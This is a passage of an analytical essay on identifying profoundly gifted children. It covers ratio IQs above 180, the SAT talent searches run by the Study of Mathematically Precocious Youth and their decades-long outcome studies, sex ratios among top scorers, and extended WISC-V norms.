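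Terman's figures are further from the normal curve. He told Hollingworth that 15 of the 643 children in his main sample had scored 180 or more. In a school population of about 168,000, that is one in 11,000, or about 300 times the expected rate. Some of these scores reached 180 only because he corrected them. A girl called Verda, who passed every task at 11 years 7 months, had an IQ of 168 before correction and 186 after. But there could not plausibly be enough such cases to explain the whole discrepancy.

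The main problem is that a ratio of two ages has no reason to follow a normal curve. Children improve quickly when they are young and more slowly later, so the step from the average six-year-old to the average eight-year-old is larger than the step from fourteen to sixteen. Suppose that average ability rises with the logarithm of age, and that children of any given age are spread around their average in a normal curve of constant width. A child's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is then proportional to

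ln(mental age) − ln(actual age) = ln(IQ / 100)

In other words, the logarithm of IQ, rather than IQ itself, follows the normal curve. If one standard deviation above average corresponds to an IQ of 116, then 180 is ln(1.80) / ln(1.16), or 3.96 standard deviations above average. About one child in 27,000 would score that high. The real growth curve is surely not an exact logarithm, but under this simple assumption an IQ of 180 is about 130 times as common as it would be if IQ itself followed the normal curve, even though the children are no more able.

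Differences between age groups have a similar effect. If the standard deviation of ratio IQs is 20 at some ages instead of 16, a score of 180 at those ages is only four standard deviations above average, or one in 31,600. Even if only a tenth of children are at such an age, scores of 180 become about twelve times as common overall. Chance error and repeated testing add a few more such scores.

Hollingworth wrote that children above 180 IQ were probably more common than one in a million, because IQ is a ratio and not a measurement in equal units. She guessed that there were one, two, three or more per million. Terman's rate is about 90 per million, though she doubted that California's city children were typical of the country.

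Mental ages above 16 are a separate problem, because they don't match the average performance at any age. C's mental age of 18 years 6 months depended on the credits Terman chose for the hardest tasks. A child older than about 8 years 11 months needs a mental age above 16 to score 180, and C, F and L all qualified with mental ages in that range. Child A's 187 at six is easier to interpret, because it means he performed like an average twelve-year-old. Some specialists in gifted children nevertheless kept using ratio IQs long after test publishers had abandoned them.

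### What twelve case histories can support

The twelve children were not a random sample, and some came to Hollingworth's attention because they were having trouble at school, so the proportions found among them can't be generalised. For example, 8 of the 12 were boys, but 12 of the 19 earlier cases that she collected from other authors were girls.

The same problem affects her claims about social adjustment. She believed that children with an IQ of roughly 125 to 155 got on best with others, and that children far above this range tended to become isolated because they had so little in common with others their age. Some of the cases fit. Child A's classmates called him "Sleeping Beauty" and picked him last for games. Child C's teachers thought him odd. Child F became a chronic truant who spent his days in the public library and at a chess club. However, Child B organised clubs and was one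 of the most popular children in her school, and Child I was among the best-liked pupils in her class. Children G and J also seem to have got on well. We can't tell from twelve cases how common isolation is at this level, or whether it is more common than at an IQ of 140.

C's history is the best evidence for her explanation. At nine he moved from an ordinary class to one with 25 children whose IQs ranged from 150 to 175. They respected his knowledge and elected him monitor, and a year later he chose to stay with them rather than go on to high school. Since things improved when his classmates changed, at least part of his earlier trouble probably came from the group he had been in. He was also growing up and getting more attention from adults, which may have helped.

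Much of the evidence on character rests on Hollingworth's own judgement, and she was fond of these children. She gave F, at ten, the highest possible rating for willpower, prudence and common sense. He later dropped out of college twice, and Harry Hollingworth notes that others who knew F disagreed with many of her ratings. She also rated C's sense of humour as extraordinary, but his teacher rated it average or below. In 1933 she gave a personality questionnaire to 55 adolescents with childhood IQs between 135 and 190. They scored as less neurotic and more self-sufficient than college students, which doesn't suggest widespread maladjustment, but most of them had IQs well below 180.

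Her evidence that the children kept their lead is stronger. In one follow-up, 116 children who had scored above 130 took Army Alpha about ten years later, and 82% scored as high as the top 1% of army recruits. In another, she and a colleague tested 21 young adults with childhood IQs of 133 or higher. Five of them, who she says had scored above 180 on their first test, got the highest CAVD scores and the most academic honours. This suggests that differences within the top 1% matter, which Terman's comparison had left unclear. But five is a small number, and one of them, a nationally ranked chess player, is apparently F, whose first recorded IQ was 162, not above 180. The honours are weaker evidence than the test scores, because Hollingworth had helped to sponsor C's education.

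The best defence of her method is that she had no practical alternative. Even at Terman's rate, a representative sample with twelve children above 180 would need about 130,000 children, and the Stanford-Binet had to be given to one child at a time. Group averages would also have hidden much of what she found by following individuals. And some of her conclusions don't need a representative sample. One child who passes everything on a test and then keeps improving on a harder one is enough to show that the first test has a ceiling.

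## The SAT given to twelve-year-olds

Hollingworth gave adult tests to children she already knew were exceptional. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Julian Stanley began using the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) to find such children. American universities use the SAT to select applicants of about 17. At the time, it had a mathematical and a verbal part, each scored from 200 to 800.

### From one boy to a talent search

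Stanley tells the story in Benbow and Lubinski's *Intellectual Talent* (1996), which grew out of a symposium in his honour. In the summer of 1968, a computing instructor told him about Joseph Bates, an eighth grader taking a summer course at Johns Hopkins University. Stanley worked mostly on measurement and statistics and was reluctant to get involved. In January 1969, when Bates was 13, Stanley gave him the SAT and several other tests meant for college applicants, because he thought a boy who could handle college courses could also handle college-level tests.

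According to Nature (2016), Bates scored well above the threshold for admission to Johns Hopkins. Stanley looked for a high school that would let Bates take mainly advanced courses, but the heads he asked thought the idea ridiculous. Bates enrolled at Johns Hopkins instead, and by 17 he had a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science. A second thirteen-year-old, Jonathan Edwards, followed him there and also earned excellent grades.

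Stanley then sent the new Spencer Foundation a four-and-a-half-page proposal and received $266,100 over five years. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) began on 1 September 1971. Stanley ran it with two doctoral students, Lynn Fox and Daniel Keating, who later compared Terman's sample with the normal curve.

In March 1972 they held their first talent search, for about 450 pupils from the Baltimore area. The pupils were 12 to 14 years old and in the top 5% for their grade. Of these, 396 took two mathematics tests, the mathematical part of the SAT and a College Board achievement test, and the others took only science tests. Camilla Benbow and Stanley later published the SAT scores in *Sex Differences in Mathematical Ability* (1980). With boys and girls combined, the results were:

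| Grade | Pupils | Average | Highest | Above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 167 | 443 | 740 | 4% |
| Eighth or above | 229 | 499 | 790 | 16% |
| All | 396 | 475 | 790 | 11% |

High school seniors who took the SAT at that time averaged 484. The eighth graders did slightly better than these college applicants, who were four years older, and the seventh graders were not far behind. The children's scores were nearly as spread out as the seniors', with a standard deviation of about 103 points compared with roughly 115, even though school tests had placed all these children within the same few percentiles. Keating told Nature that the first big surprise was how many of them could solve problems they had not seen in class.

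### The two steps

Later searches kept the same two-step design, in which pupils who score high on an ordinary test for their own grade can then take the SAT. Many schools give the first test anyway. By 1981 most searches required a score at the 97th percentile or above in mathematics, verbal areas or overall ability. A child with outstanding mathematics and ordinary vocabulary could therefore qualify, but might not have qualified for Terman's search.

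The first test should let most of the best pupils through, but it doesn't have to rank them. Suppose it has a reliability of 0.90 and its scores follow a normal curve. A child whose true level is at the 99th percentile then has about an 85% chance of scoring above the 97th percentile and a 96% chance of scoring above the 95th. If the reliability is only 0.70, which is possible near a test's ceiling, the chance of scoring above the 97th percentile falls to 55%. A child whose level is one in 10,000 would almost certainly pass in all these cases, so a strict first cutoff mainly excludes children just inside the top 1%.

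Stanley called children mathematically precocious if they scored at least 500 on the mathematical part of the SAT before they turned 13. For the verbal part, which he added in 1973, the threshold was 430. He wrote that each score marked at least the top 1% of the age group. This is an inference, because searches give the SAT only to children who have passed the first step, but the 1972 results roughly agree with it. A normal curve fitted to the seventh graders' scores puts 27% of them above 500. If they were typical of the top 5% of their grade, that is about 1.4% of all seventh graders. Some of those tested had already turned 13, so the share for younger children would be a little lower.

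Supporters of out-of-level testing usually argue that the harder test spreads out children who tied on the school test and has a smaller standard error for them, so their scores regress less towards the average on a retest.

Comparing pupils with older students also helps a school decide what to teach. *The Best-Kept Secret in Gifted Education* (Shoplik, 2016) recommends above-level tests for deciding what a pupil is ready to learn next and whether to move the pupil ahead in a subject. A school can't decide either from a percentile among twelve-year-olds. George (1979) also defended the searches partly on cost and feasibility.

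### Reasoning or early learning

A twelve-year-old could score 600 because the child reasons unusually well or because someone taught the child unusually early. Stanley and Benbow favoured the first explanation. The SAT's mathematics questions were designed to need nothing beyond ninth-grade knowledge. A seventeen-year-old had usually seen the methods and had to pick the right one, but most of the seventh graders hadn't studied algebra and had to work out a method themselves.

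Suppose a question asks for two consecutive odd numbers that add up to 56. A student who knows algebra writes n + (n + 2) = 56 and solves for n. A child who doesn't know algebra can notice that the numbers must lie on either side of 28, so they are 27 and 29. Benbow and Stanley described this difference using Benjamin Bloom's classification of educational goals. They suggested that the SAT tests "application" in high school students and "analysis", the next level up, in gifted seventh graders.

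The mathematician Arnold Ross ran a summer programme for talented high school students at Ohio State University, and several of his best students had done very well on the SAT as children. But in his chapter of *Intellectual Talent*, he says the test detects early competence in the basic skills that schools traditionally teach. He considered this competence a promising sign of creativity, but thought standardised tests could not measure creativity itself. On this reading, a high score shows that a child has learned the material early, which could be due to talent, a keen parent or an unusual school.

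Another chapter, by the sociologist James Coleman, has some indirect evidence. He compared American pupils who dropped out after tenth grade with pupils who had the same test scores and stayed. Over two years, the dropouts gained 44% as much in verbal skills as those who stayed, but only 10% as much in mathematics. He concluded that people learn mathematics mostly at school. If so, few twelve-year-olds would have learned algebra at home, and high scores at that age must come mainly from reasoning. However, teenagers who leave school early are a poor guide to children who enjoy mathematics and whose parents enter them for a talent search.

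Both explanations are probably partly true, in proportions that vary from child to child. A child who scores 500 without having studied algebra may well reason better than one who scores 550 after a year of it. To compare the two, an examiner needs to know what each has studied, which the SAT score doesn't include.

The distinction matters less for placement than for estimating how far a child could eventually go. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) recommends these tests partly because they show more accurately what pupils have already learned. A child who has mastered the seventh-grade syllabus doesn't need to be taught it again, whether the child learned it alone or with a tutor.

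### Whether a score means the same at 12 as at 17

The same score may not mean the same thing for seventh graders and high school students if they reach their answers in different ways. For the scores to be comparable, the test has to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Two chapters of *Intellectual Talent* examine this using answers to the mathematical part of the January 1981 SAT.

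Benbow and Wolins compared the answers of 8,879 seventh graders who had passed the first step of a talent search with those of 7,351 high school students, most of them bound for college. For each of the 59 questions, they calculated the percentage of each group who answered correctly and converted it to a scale based on the normal curve, so that gaps on easy and hard questions would be comparable. If some questions depended heavily on lessons that only the older students had received, those questions should have ranked much higher in difficulty for the seventh graders than for the high school students.

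The same questions were generally hard for both age groups. The correlation between the two groups' question difficulties was 0.95 for both boys and girls. The older students did better, but only by about 10 percentage points per question among boys and 8 among girls. The seventh graders left 12% to 14% of the answers blank, compared with 6% to 8% for the older students. Benbow and Wolins concluded that the test measured individual differences with comparable precision at both ages.

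The reported figures suggest a more cautious conclusion. A correlation of 0.95 is easy to get when a test contains some very easy questions and some very hard ones, because both age groups will find the same questions easy and the same ones hard. The gap between the age groups varied a lot from question to question. For boys it averaged 0.26 on the converted scale, and the reported variances imply a standard deviation across questions of about 0.22. So if half of the seventh-grade boys answered a question correctly, the figure for older boys would typically be between 52% and 68%. The difference between boys and girls of the same age varied much less across questions.

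Nine of the 59 questions were easier for the seventh graders than for the high school students. These seemed to need abstract reasoning more than advanced knowledge, though Benbow and Wolins didn't systematically analyse the content of all the questions. This is some of the best evidence for Stanley's view, since early teaching would not explain why the seventh graders did better on these nine in particular. But the results also imply that schooling helped the older students on many of the other questions. Because the study compared whole groups, it can't show whether a twelve-year-old and a seventeen-year-old with the same total score were equally likely to answer each question correctly.

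Minor and Benbow used the same test to ask whether the questions hang together in the same way at both ages. They sorted the questions into 15 small sets of arithmetic, algebra, geometry and miscellaneous problems, and applied factor analysis, which explains the correlations between scores by a smaller number of underlying abilities. They assumed three such abilities, one for each main subject, and tested three increasingly strict assumptions about the two age groups. A larger chi-square or residual means a worse fit:

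| Assumption | Chi-square | Typical residual, high school | Typical residual, seventh grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern of abilities | 573 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Also the same strength of relation between ability and score | 1,533 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Also the same amount of error | 1,783 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

The first assumption fits well and the second noticeably worse, so Minor and Benbow accept only the first. They describe the age groups as structurally but not quantitatively similar. A 100-point gap doesn't necessarily represent the same difference in ability at both ages, and they advise against interpreting seventh graders' scores in the same way as high school students'. When they compared boys with girls of the same age, all three assumptions held.

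Sample selection may explain part of the difference. The seventh graders had all scored near the top on an earlier test, so they differed less in ability. The SAT was also harder for them, and questions that almost nobody in a group can answer are only weakly related to ability in that group. Both effects would reduce the correlations between the sets of questions.

Minor and Benbow also found that arithmetic played a larger role in the seventh graders' results, which they take as support for the idea that younger children solve the problems by more general reasoning. The finding fits the rival explanation equally well, because children who have learned arithmetic but not algebra would presumably rely on arithmetic too. The three abilities were so highly correlated at both ages (0.84 to 0.92 in seventh grade and 0.91 to 0.97 in high school) that one general mathematical ability may account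 for most of the scores.

Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016) returned to the problem in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups* because they found little research on it, even though professional standards require evidence of validity when a test is used with a new population. Their first study compared gifted middle school students with older students on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a common school achievement test. As in the 1981 data, the order of difficulty of the questions was similar for both groups.

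In Warne and colleagues' second study, gifted middle school students and high school students answered SAT mathematics questions. The two groups had similar scores on a separate intelligence test, but the high school students worked faster and were more familiar with the content. Since intelligence scores are usually relative to age, the older students may also have been more able in absolute terms. The researchers conclude that most questions work similarly in both groups, but the local curriculum and a child's educational history can make some work differently.

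Speed matters on the real SAT, which in 1981 gave students an hour for the 59 questions. A child who has to invent a method may run out of time on problems he or she could have solved, in which case the score would underestimate the child's reasoning. Together, the three studies give good support for using the SAT to rank twelve-year-olds with similar schooling, but much less for saying that a twelve-year-old with 600 has the same mathematical ability as a seventeen-year-old with 600.

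### What a harder test leaves unsolved

The SAT also has a ceiling, a problem Hollingworth had with Army Alpha. One of Ross's students scored the maximum of 800 in mathematics at twelve. In Ross's programme he had to compete with other very able students for the first time, which shook his confidence. He could not have predicted from his SAT score where he would stand among them. Stanley estimated that one child in 10,000 scores 700 or more in mathematics before age 13, so the top 100 points have to cover the whole range of ability from that level up.

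The College Board, which owns the SAT, has also changed it several times. In 1995 it adjusted the scale because average scores had fallen well below 500. Stanley's verbal threshold of 430 became 510 for the same performance. The adjustment also lowered the verbal ceiling. In the College Board's conversion table, old verbal scores of 730 and above all became 800, so the new scale no longer distinguished among children who scored in that range.

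Changes in content are harder to correct for. The College Board added second-year algebra in 2005 and some trigonometry in 2016. Stanley's argument depended on questions that needed only ninth-grade knowledge. The more advanced material a test includes, the more a twelve-year-old's score will depend on early teaching. Since 2024 American students have taken a digital version whose second half is easier or harder depending on their answers in the first. This should give very able children more questions at their level, but the maximum is still 800. The two studies in *Intellectual Talent* used a single form of the test from 1981, so their results may not apply to the current one.

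Another problem is that the children who take part are volunteers. A child needs a qualifying score, a school or programme that passes on the invitation, and parents who respond to it. The search misses talented children whose families never hear of it, and raising the test's ceiling does not help find them. A participant's percentile among other participants also depends on who entered that year.

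The meaning of a child's score depends on the comparison group. In 1972 a mathematics score of 500 was slightly above the average for high school seniors who took the SAT. It was at about the 73rd percentile among the seventh graders in the Baltimore search, and in roughly the top 1% among all children under 13. The comparison with seniors is the most useful for a school that is considering algebra for a twelve-year-old, although seniors who take the SAT are an above-average group.

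### From universities to schools

In 1979 Stanley persuaded Johns Hopkins to set up a separate office for the searches, later called the Center for Talented Youth, and SMPY helped Duke, Northwestern and the University of Denver start their own. By the mid-1990s, between 150,000 and 200,000 children in the United States were taking part each year. Some searches used the ACT, another college admission test, instead of the SAT. The universities also offered fast-paced summer courses. These began with a mathematics class that SMPY organised in June 1972 for about twenty children, most of whom had just finished sixth grade.

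Duke closed its programme in 2021, but above-level testing continues elsewhere, mainly at universities. Shoplik wrote in 2016 that universities with centres for gifted education used it extensively and that schools seldom did. In *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools*, she and three colleagues argue that fifty years of talent searches have produced a well-established procedure for giving these tests and interpreting the results, and that schools can now use it themselves (Lupkowski-Shoplik, Hinshaw and colleagues, 2025). Their main reason is that a summer programme challenges a child for only a few weeks, whereas a school can do so all year. If schools gave the harder test to every pupil who passed the first step, they would also reach children whose parents would never have applied.

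## What early SAT scores predicted in adult life

A twelve-year-old who could score 500 on the mathematical part of the SAT and one who could score 700 would both score at or near the maximum on a school test for their own grade. If the 200-point difference were only chance error, it would predict nothing about their later lives. SMPY followed its participants into middle age, so researchers could check whether such differences predicted how their lives went.

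Stanley originally planned one survey, after high school. According to Lubinski and Benbow, in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, this grew into a study meant to last fifty years. Benbow took charge of it in 1986, and the psychologist David Lubinski joined her as co-director in 1991. It has five cohorts:

| Cohort | People | Years identified | Age | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
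| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 12–13 | SAT mathematics 390 or verbal 370 (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | 12 | SAT mathematics 500 or verbal 430 (top 1 in 200) |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | 12 | SAT mathematics 700 or verbal 630 (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | 12–14 | Top 3% on part of a school achievement test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | Graduate students in leading American mathematics, science and engineering departments |

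The cohorts total 5,311 people, including the graduate students, who serve mainly as a comparison group. Most of the long-term results come from the first three cohorts. The plan was to survey the talent-search participants at ages 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65, and the oldest are now reaching 65.

### Differences within the top 1%

Twenty years after the test, 30% of the participants who had scored 500 or more on either part had a doctorate (Lubinski and Benbow count medical and law degrees as well as PhDs). Among those who had scored 700 or more, 50% had one. Only 1% or 2% of Americans earn a doctorate. Researchers often express such differences as an odds ratio. The odds of having a doctorate were 3 to 7 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.3.

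Those two groups came from different searches, which covered different regions. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow made a cleaner comparison. They took 1,975 people from the searches of the 1970s, all in the top 1% for mathematics, ranked them by their mathematics scores, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter, roughly 490 people each. According to *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006), by age 33 the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents, and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

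*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) shows a similar pattern for more than 2,300 people, divided into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter was well ahead of the bottom quarter on rare outcomes: doctorates, scientific and literary publications, patents, and incomes in the top 5% of the population. Even the bottom quarter did far better than Americans in general.

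Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a study of 2,409 participants, who between them had 817 patents and 93 books. Eighteen had tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at a top-50 university, and their average mathematics score at 13 had been 697. A school test would have given most of these eighteen about the same score as the other 2,391. But eighteen is a small number, and their average doesn't show how many children who scored 700 went on to such posts.

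Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow found this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which grouped 1,586 people from the top 1% by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. High scorers' additional patents and publications are therefore not explained solely by their getting more advanced degrees. The comparison may understate the role of ability, because people who earned a doctorate despite a relatively low score presumably had other strengths, such as persistence, that also help in research.

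### The top 1 in 10,000

Lubinski and colleagues (2006) followed up 286 men and 94 women from the third cohort at an average age of 33.6 and compared them with 586 of the graduate students from the fifth cohort, who were about two years older. About 52% of the talent-search group had doctorates. They were about as likely as the former graduate students to hold tenure-track posts at top-50 universities, and much more likely to have incomes above $250,000. A smaller share had at least one patent (14.5%, compared with 26.6%), though the figure was 19% among those who had qualified through mathematics.

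These results are remarkable for a test taken at twelve, since the other group had already been admitted to leading graduate programmes. In one comparison, the researchers counted people as high achievers if they had a medical degree, earned at least $100,000 or had a tenure-track post at a top-50 university. The talent-search group had 43% who qualified, compared with 30% of the graduate students. This comparison is not entirely fair, because people who chose graduate school in engineering or physics seldom become doctors.

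Later studies looked at 320 members of the third cohort at about age 38 (Vanderbilt University, 2014) and at 259 people who had reached the same level in Duke's talent search. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center reports the Duke group's achievements by age 40.

| Accomplishment | SMPY | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
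| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

The Duke study is a good replication because a different university identified the children, mostly in other states. Both groups had rates far above those of the general population. But the groups also differed from each other, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in publications, so the exact percentages depend on more than the cutoff score.

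These groups' lead over the rest of the top 1% is harder to measure. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the 1970s searches for about four decades, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. In the SMPY and Duke groups combined, about 6% did (35 of 579). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The 1970s participants had about ten more years to get tenure, so the real difference is probably larger, but tenure alone doesn't establish it. The differences in doctorates are much clearer.

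### What mathematical, verbal and spatial strengths predicted

Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, separated the level of a participant's scores (mathematics plus verbal) from their "tilt" (mathematics minus verbal). A child with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same level as a child with those scores reversed, but their tilts are +200 and −200. Level was related to how much people accomplished, and tilt was related to whether their accomplishments were in science and technology or in literature.

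The same distinction held among the top 1 in 10,000. In 2001 Lubinski and three colleagues published a survey of 320 of them in their early twenties. The mathematical and verbal groups were already heading for different occupations. By midlife, those who had produced mainly literary work tended to have had higher verbal than mathematics scores as children, and the reverse was true of those who had produced mainly scientific or technical work. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 on one part of the SAT were close to the top-1% cutoff on the other.

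The SAT does not test spatial ability. In the late 1970s, SMPY gave 563 of its participants spatial tests made for high school seniors. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Researchers sorted these 160 into four groups: arts, humanities, law and social science; biology and medicine; science and engineering; and patents. Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation between the groups, and spatial scores for another 7.5%. People with patents tended to have been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability. That is a respectable result for tests taken 35 years earlier, though 82% of the variation remains unexplained. The analysis also left out the 403 people with no patent or publication, so it shows how well the scores predicted the field people succeeded in, not whether they would succeed.

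### Prediction and causation

These results are good evidence that score differences above the usual ceiling are more than chance error, because chance error on a test taken at age 12 would not predict who holds patents at 40. They don't show that the differences measure reasoning ability alone. A child who scores 700 partly because a parent is a mathematician may keep that advantage for decades, and the score would predict success then too.

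Comparisons with the general population are the weakest evidence about what caused the participants' later achievements. SMPY's participants were volunteers with supportive families, and they would probably have earned more doctorates than average even with ordinary scores. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the participants avoids much of this problem, since both quarters volunteered.

Family background could still differ between the quarters. In the United States, children whose parents are in the top 1% of incomes are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. A convincing test would compare siblings, or children with similar parents, whose scores differ.

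The 2006 study's figures suggest that families may matter even when scores are equally high. About 30% of the talent-search group had at least one parent born abroad. Among the 43% of the group who met the study's definition of high achievement, 41% did. If these percentages apply to all 380 people, about 59% of those with a foreign-born parent were high achievers, compared with about 36% of the others. We can't tell whether the cause was parental education, ambition, choice of career or something else. But everyone in the group had passed the same very high cutoff, so SAT scores are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

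Another complication is that some of the predictive power of early SAT scores may come from the opportunities they opened up. According to Nature, Stanley aimed to improve the children's prospects as well as study them. A high score could bring an invitation to a summer course, advice from SMPY staff, and a strong argument for skipping a grade.

Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which participants who had more acceleration later produced more creative work, such as scientific publications, than others of similar ability. This is encouraging, but schools and parents don't choose children for acceleration at random, and they probably favour the keenest. In the survey published in 2001, 95% of the top 1 in 10,000 had used some form of acceleration, so there was almost no one of similar ability without it to compare them with. The evidence that acceleration did no lasting harm is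 stronger. A study of 1,636 participants over 35 years found no sign of damage to their psychological well-being.

Opportunity also changes over time. Lubinski and colleagues compare the proportion of people with doctorates in three studies of the top 1%:

| Study | Started | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

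Men earned doctorates at nearly the same rate in SMPY as in Terman's study half a century earlier, while the rate for women was five or six times as high. The women in the two studies were in roughly the same part of the ability range, but a high score predicted a doctorate for women only once universities and employers had opened up to them.

Missing replies are a smaller problem. More than 80% of those approached for the 2006 follow-up responded. Successful people may be more likely to respond, but even if none of the nonrespondents had a doctorate, the overall rate would have been about 42% instead of 52%. Such a bias might also help explain why the later study of 320 people found only 44%, since aging alone wouldn't lower the rate. For outcomes that only a few per cent achieve, a handful of missing people matters more.

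### Whether ability stops mattering above a threshold

In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams draws largely on SMPY's results to reject the common belief that intelligence matters only up to a point, most often put at an IQ of 120. In 2005 Muller and colleagues made a similar claim about their fellow scientists, writing that there was little evidence that people with the very highest scores on standardised tests had more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and colleagues quote this and reply that the quartile comparison and their own follow-up directly contradict it.

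The reply is convincing for the outcomes measured. If ability stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% would have had similar numbers of patents and science doctorates, unless some other advantage also rose with the scores.

Lubinski and Benbow think the threshold idea survived because earlier studies were poorly designed to test it. A low ceiling can create a false threshold. Suppose the chance of holding a patent rises steadily from 5% at the bottom of the top 1% to 20% at the top. If everyone in that range gets the maximum score, researchers will see one group with an average rate and miss the rise. The fifth cohort came close to this. On the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American test for graduate school, the men averaged 750 and the women 736 out of a maximum of 800, so the test could not have distinguished much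 between their levels of mathematical ability.

Research on graduate admissions is often cited as evidence that test scores predict little. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* reports a study in which GRE verbal and quantitative scores correlated only 0.18 and 0.19 with first-year grades in graduate psychology. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in grades. But graduate schools admit few people with low scores, which reduces the correlation, and grades also have a ceiling. A meta-analysis that corrected for the narrow range of scores and for unreliable measurement estimated the correlations at 0.34 and 0.38. These are still modest, and they concern the whole range of applicants more than its top end.

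A weaker version of the threshold view holds that ability still matters among very able people, but other things matter more. The evidence fits this view quite well. In a study of 677 SMPY participants, the researchers judged that only 12% had become eminent in their careers by 50. In a follow-up of the fifth cohort at 50, those who had become leaders in science and engineering had been more interested in their subjects as students, more self-confident, and more willing to spend time on their work than the others. Talent-search men in their thirties worked an average of 48 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 11, so some worked nearly twice as long as others.

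Income figures show that broad measures of success are weak and that statistics about the tail need care. One of the original participants wrote a 2015 blog post with the same title as the 2014 study, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*. He was surprised that married men in his group had a median salary of only $150,000, and found it even harder to believe that the figure for the top 1% was only $400,000, given all the doctors and chief executives. The journal later published a correction explaining that the figures labelled as the top 1% were for the top 10%.

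The same participant noted that children in the 1970s took the SAT "cold", without practice tests. If some families now prepare their children for months, a score of 700 may predict less than it used to.

The follow-ups also can't show whether differences in ability keep mattering at ever higher levels, for example whether a person at 1 in a million will achieve more than a person at 1 in 100,000. The top quarter of the top 1% begins at about 1 in 400, and the third cohort extends the evidence to 1 in 10,000. The SAT is too easy to distinguish levels of ability beyond that, and Lubinski and Benbow acknowledge that its ceiling already limited some children's scores before they were 13.

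### The changing sex ratio above 700

In 1983 Benbow and Stanley reported that, among talent-search participants tested before they turned 13, boys outnumbered girls by about 2 to 1 at scores of 500 or more in mathematics, 4 to 1 at 600 or more, and 13 to 1 at 700 or more. In 2010 Wai and colleagues, using thirty years of data from Duke's search, reported that the 13 to 1 ratio had fallen to about 4 to 1 by the early 1990s and then levelled off. The fall counts against the view, which some people based on the famous 13 to 1 figure, that the ratio reflected a fixed biological difference.

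Ratios of boys to girls this far up the scale are very sensitive to small changes in the groups' scores. Suppose boys' and girls' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and the cutoff admits one child in 10,000. A ratio of 13 to 1 then requires a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations between the two averages, and a ratio of 4 to 1 requires a gap of about 0.35. These gaps differ by only about 4 IQ points. If boys' scores are more spread out than girls', as many studies have found, the gap in averages can be smaller still.

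The ratio also depends on a small number of girls. With 260 boys and 20 girls above the cutoff, it is 13 to 1. Ten more girls would lower it to less than 9 to 1. Changes in which girls hear about the search and decide to enter could therefore have a large effect.

Genetic differences between the sexes could not have changed much in ten years, so the drop must have come mostly from something else. Girls may have taken more mathematics, had more encouragement at home and at school, or entered the searches in greater numbers. We can't tell from the ratios alone which of these explanations is right, or what causes the remaining imbalance. A ratio that stays at 4 to 1 for two decades could reflect biology, social conditions that stopped changing, or both.

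## Extended norms for the Wechsler children's test

Talent searches get past a test's ceiling by giving children harder questions. A publisher can instead keep the same questions and lengthen the table that turns answers into scores. Pearson has done this twice for the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC). Silverman writes in *The Measurement of Giftedness* that psychologists around the world use the Wechsler scales more than any other individual IQ test to identify gifted children. The longer tables for the fifth edition (WISC-V) go up to an IQ of 210.

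### From answers to an IQ

The WISC-V, published in 2014 for children aged 6 to 16, consists of short subtests, such as defining words or copying patterns with blocks. For each subtest, the examiner uses a table to convert the child's raw score to a scaled score, with a separate table for every four months of age. Scaled scores have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a normal maximum of 19, which is three standard deviations above the mean.

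The examiner then adds the scaled scores and looks up the sum in a second table, which gives a composite score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The Verbal Comprehension Index combines two subtests, Similarities and Vocabulary, and the full-scale IQ combines seven. A scaled score of 19 is three standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 145 on the composite scale. Two scores of 19 give a verbal comprehension score of 155, however, because most children who score that high on one subtest score lower on the other. In the ordinary tables, the highest possible verbal comprehension score is 155 and the highest possible full-scale IQ is 160.

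*Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the maximum score to 28 for subtests and 210 for composites. A child who would have received the old subtest maximum of 19 can now receive 19 to 28, depending on how many raw points they earned beyond the minimum for 19.

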